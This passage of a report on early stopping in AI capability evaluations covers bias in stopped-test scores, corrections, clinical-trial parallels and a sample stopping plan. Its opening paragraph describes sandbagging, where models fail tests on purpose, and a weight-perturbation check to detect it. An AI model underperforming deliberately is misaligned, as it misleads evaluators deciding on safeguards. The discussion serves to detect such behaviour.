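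The paper suggests keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it would have afterwards. Evaluators can also look for evidence beyond the scores. The paper cites earlier experiments in which small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, improved the performance of models that researchers had prompted or trained to sandbag. A higher score after such a change would be a warning that the model had failed deliberately. This check requires access to the weights, so an outside evaluator who can only use the model through an interface cannot run it.

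## What should be fixed before testing and reported afterwards?

Before testing, an evaluator should fix everything that can affect when the test stops, and afterwards report how the run ended as well as the verdict. A sound stopping rule preserves the verdict's error rates, but the pass rate at the moment of stopping is usually too extreme, and the skipped trials leave no data for answering other questions.

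### Five passes out of five

Wald's test of 20% against 40% stops with the verdict "reached" if the model passes its first five trials. A model with a true success rate of 40% does this about 1% of the time, and an evaluator who reports the score at that point will report 100%. If the same run continued to the 54 trials of the fixed-sample test, the model's score would average about 46%.

The test stops at the upper limit because the results are unusually good, so the score tends to overstate the model's true pass rate. If the test ends with "reached" within 23 trials, the observed pass rate is at least 43%, even if the true rate is 30%. Similarly, unusually bad results make scores at the lower limit too low. For example, eleven straight failures give a score of 0%.

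Testing in batches reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose an evaluator tests a pass rate of 20% against 50% in batches of ten, up to 40 trials. The verdict is "reached" at 6 or more passes in 10 trials, 9 in 20, 12 in 30 or 13 in 40. It is "not reached" at 0 passes in 10 trials, or at most 3 in 20, 6 in 30 or 12 in 40. The table covers every possible sequence of batch results for a model with a true pass rate of 50%.

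| Trials when the test stopped | Share of runs | Average observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 66% |
| 20 | 38% | 51% |
| 30 | 15% | 44% |
| 40 | 8% | 38% |

For a model with a true rate of 50%, runs that stop early overstate the rate by 16 points and runs that go to the end understate it by 12. The average over all runs is 54.5%. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the average is 17.4%. The gap between the two models therefore appears to be 37 points instead of 30.

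### Medical trials that stopped early

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that researchers had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work against 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not stopped early. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials stopped early as in the others, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials showed a treatment cutting the risk by 20%, those stopped early would typically show a cut of 43%.

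The gap depended mostly on how many events, such as deaths, the stopped trial had counted. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had a stopping rule planned in advance, but after Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a rule made no significant difference to the gap.

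Several statisticians objected in an exchange of letters, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that Bassler's team had sorted the trials by their results, since a trial stops early only if its results are very good, and then found that the two groups' results differed. The batch example supports them, since runs of the same 50% model average 66% if they stop at the first look and 47% if they continue. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that averaging all the trials of a question, including the stopped ones, gives a fair answer, and that leaving those out would bias the average.

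Bassler and colleagues replied that stopped trials also looked better than the average of all trials, with a ratio of 0.85. But this comparison has the same weakness, because the first-look runs in the example also beat the average of all runs. The critics seem right that neither ratio measures a flaw in the stopping rules. The study still supports a narrower warning that someone who sees only the stopped trial should expect later results to be less impressive, especially if the trial was small.

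The most practical objection came from Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, two of whom helped create the group-sequential designs described earlier. They agreed that early stopping tends to overstate a benefit, but said statisticians could correct for this and should not prolong trials just to get a better estimate, because patients would keep receiving the worse treatment. AI evaluators seldom face that dilemma because they can act on the verdict at once and continue testing.

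### Correcting the score

One correction starts with the result of the first trial. That trial always takes place, so the stopping rule cannot affect its result, which is an unbiased, though very rough, estimate of the success rate. The evaluator then averages this estimate over all the orders of results that would have ended the test at the same point.

In the earlier run of Wald's test that ended with six passes and three failures, the raw score is 67%. Those results can occur in 50 different orders that end the test at exactly the ninth trial. Of these, 30 start with a pass, so the corrected score is 60%. Five straight passes can occur in only one order, so the corrected score is still 100%. The correction makes the average over many runs right, but one extreme run can still give a score far from the true pass rate.

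Different corrections can move the same estimate in opposite directions. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) works through a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The trial narrowly missed its limit for stopping at the interim look and continued. At the end, the share of patients with relief was 13.7 percentage points higher on the extract. Methods that are correct on average over all possible runs lowered this to between 12.8 and 13.4 points. Methods that are correct for trials that continue past the interim look raised it to between 17.2 and 19.1, because such trials tend to understate the benefit. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer the second kind but note that statisticians have not agreed on this. *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* (Grayling and Wason, 2022)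 compares nine methods and finds that the standard unbiased one often has a large error once the stopping point is known.

Clinical researchers rarely use these methods. Robertson and colleagues cite a review in which only 3 of 46 group-sequential trials that stopped early disclosed a correction.

An AI evaluator can more simply run a fixed number of new trials after the verdict and take the score from those alone. A hundred independent trials give an interval of at most about ±10 points. Discarding the earlier data wastes only computing, whereas in medicine Robertson and colleagues advise against it, partly because wasting patients' results may be unethical. If the budget doesn't allow more trials, a confidence sequence gives an interval that remains valid at the stopping point.

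### When to run the full set anyway

An evaluator who stops testing once a verdict is reached may have too little data to answer later questions. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% between two model generations, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the evaluator needs about 390 independent trials of each model. Tests that end after 10 to 40 trials are too short to detect such a rise reliably, and their results would also tend to exaggerate the differences between models.

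Results for parts of a benchmark are less precise than the overall score. With 1,500 independent trials, the overall score is accurate to about ±2.5 points, but the score for each of five equal subject areas only to about ±5.7. Pilditch recommends a separate stopping decision for every combination of factors likely to affect performance, such as model, task and difficulty. This keeps the detailed results precise but takes many more trials, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which parts matter.

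Early stopping also limits how much later evaluations can be shortened, because methods that choose items adaptively rely on earlier models' results. If every model gets the items in the same order and testing stops at a verdict, only models close to the threshold reach the later items. The evaluator then learns little about how models well above or below the threshold perform on those items.

Exact reproduction also becomes harder. In the batch example, two runs of the same 50% model stop at the same look only about a third of the time, although they nearly always reach the same verdict. Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive tests give models different sequences of items, which makes the models harder to compare, and that others need complete logs to reproduce the result.

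The full set is worth running if the results will serve as a reference point for a trend or a public ranking, if the evaluator needs scores for separate areas, or if the benchmark is new and nobody knows how hard its items are. An evaluator who also needs a quick verdict can get it from the stopping rule, then run the remaining trials at low priority. If those trials always run, whatever the verdict, the final score is an ordinary fixed-sample score with no stopping bias.

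### A stopping plan for one threshold

The plan below fills in the batch example for the decision about stronger safeguards, with entries in the order an evaluator would settle them.

| To fix beforehand | In this example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards against cyber misuse before release |
| Unit of analysis | One attempt at a new item, in a fresh environment, with up to 50 million tokens |
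| p0 and p1 | 20% and 50% |
| Error rates | At most 5% false alarms and 1% missed capabilities |
| Looks | After each batch of 10, once every attempt in it has finished |
| Minimum and maximum | 10 and 40 trials |
| Order of trials | Random, with the random seed on record |
| Rule for "reached" | At least 6 passes in 10 trials, 9 in 20, 12 in 30 or 13 in 40 |
| Futility rule | "Not reached" at 0 passes in 10 trials, or at most 3 in 20 or 6 in 30 |
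| Who sees interim results | One evaluator who has no part in elicitation |

Each trial uses a new item because a decision about safeguards concerns accuracy across all questions like those in the benchmark, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls generalized accuracy.

The evaluator also has to finish elicitation before the first trial, using items that aren't in the test. Suppose a team tries five prompts on 20 trials each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The prompt that does best will score about 63% on average, so its trials can't count towards the verdict.

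With this plan, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% for a model at 20%, and the missed-capability rate is 0.9% for a model at 50%. A single look after 40 trials with the same final bar gives 4.3% and 0.8%. The interim looks add very little error, and they cut the average number of trials from 40 to 28 for the model at 20% and 19 for the model at 50%. A model at 35% takes about 31 trials and gets the verdict "reached" 69% of the time, because the plan deliberately leans towards caution.

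Suppose the model passes 4 of the first ten trials and 7 of the next ten. The verdict at the second look is "reached", with 11 passes in 20. The raw score is 55%, and the correction described above, applied to the first batch instead of the first trial, gives 46%. A 95% interval that allows for the stopping rule runs from about 26% to 75%. The evaluator should report all of these, because a reader who sees only "55%" will probably take it for a measurement of the model's ability.

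Stopping early may not save enough to justify the trouble. At AISI's average price of about $10 an attempt, all 40 trials cost about $400, and running them in four batches can take four times as long as running them together. An evaluator with one model and enough machines should probably run all 40 at once. Batches make more sense for a team that tests dozens of checkpoints or pays hundreds of dollars per attempt.

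### Who sees interim results

An evaluator who knows that a model is one pass short of an alarm may rerun a doubtful failure or improve a prompt, even without meaning to influence the verdict. In clinical trials, outside monitoring committees reduce this risk. Bassler and colleagues studied 91 stopped trials, 64 of which had such a committee.

*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux et al., 2005) examined 143 such trials and found that 135 left out at least one of four items: the planned sample size, the interim analysis that led to stopping, whether a rule informed the decision, and an analysis adjusted for early stopping. These four items would be a sensible minimum for an AI evaluation to report, and the evaluator should add a log of results in the order they were counted.

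In guidance quoted by Robertson and colleagues, the FDA says researchers should choose adjusted estimates and intervals in advance and use them when reporting a group-sequential trial. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree common standards, endorsed a draft of its E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for consultation. The FDA published the draft that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation", and still listed it that way in May 2026.

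The draft E20 guideline covers changes to a clinical trial that researchers plan before it begins and then make based on its results. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the guideline's principles include controlling false alarms, estimating the treatment effect appropriately and protecting the trial's integrity. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that E20 excludes unplanned changes, even those a monitoring committee proposes.

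Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports drug companies' complaint that justifying an adaptive design under the guideline seems to take more effort than justifying a fixed one. AI evaluators could fairly raise the same complaint, since a fixed test with too few trials can also miss a dangerous capability. Evaluators should have to state the error rates of both fixed and adaptive tests.

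### What AI guidance asks for

Guidance for AI evaluators is newer and less specific. In January 2026, NIST published draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to use power analysis, a calculation of how likely a test is to detect a difference of a given size, when judging whether a benchmark has enough items. They should then choose a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against the budget. The document calls it an open research question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good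 practice. Early stopping is one way to reduce compute, so evaluators who use it cannot yet cite the document as approval and will have to justify the stopping rule directly.

According to the same document, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A written stopping plan helps with internal validity because it keeps the error rates known, and complete logs help with reproducibility. External validity depends on whether the items and the elicitation resemble real use, so a stopping rule cannot improve it.

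### Trying a rule before relying on it

AISI suggests that evaluators adopt its tool, optstop, in three steps. They first apply it to completed evaluations and check whether the estimates with early stopping match those from the full runs. They then run new evaluations in shadow mode, where every trial still runs and the tool only records where it would have stopped. If the results satisfy them, they switch on live stopping. The tool logs each stopping decision and the reason for it, so others can check a claimed saving.

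Pilditch's replays in random orders show why the first step is worthwhile. For pass/fail and continuous scores, the tool's interval contained the full run's average in all 90 replays, but for marks from 0 to 10 it usually missed, as described earlier. Evaluators who went straight to live stopping with such marks would have had no full run with which to detect the error.

A few successful replays are weak evidence about error rates, though. If a rule agrees with the full result in 20 out of 20 past evaluations, it could still disagree in up to about 14% of cases, at 95% confidence. The past evaluations may also have been easy, with the model far from the threshold. Evaluators should therefore also test the rule on simulated models with success rates at p0 and p1, which is a harder test and takes very little compute.

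Shadow mode saves nothing, but it collects the complete results needed to track trends and apply later methods. It makes sense to switch to live stopping first for routine checkpoints, where a later test can correct a mistake, and last for the decision about safeguards. AISI itself is still at an early stage with optstop. It writes that it has been exploring the tool's use cases "as one potential method" to relieve evaluation bottlenecks, not that its evaluators now rely on it.
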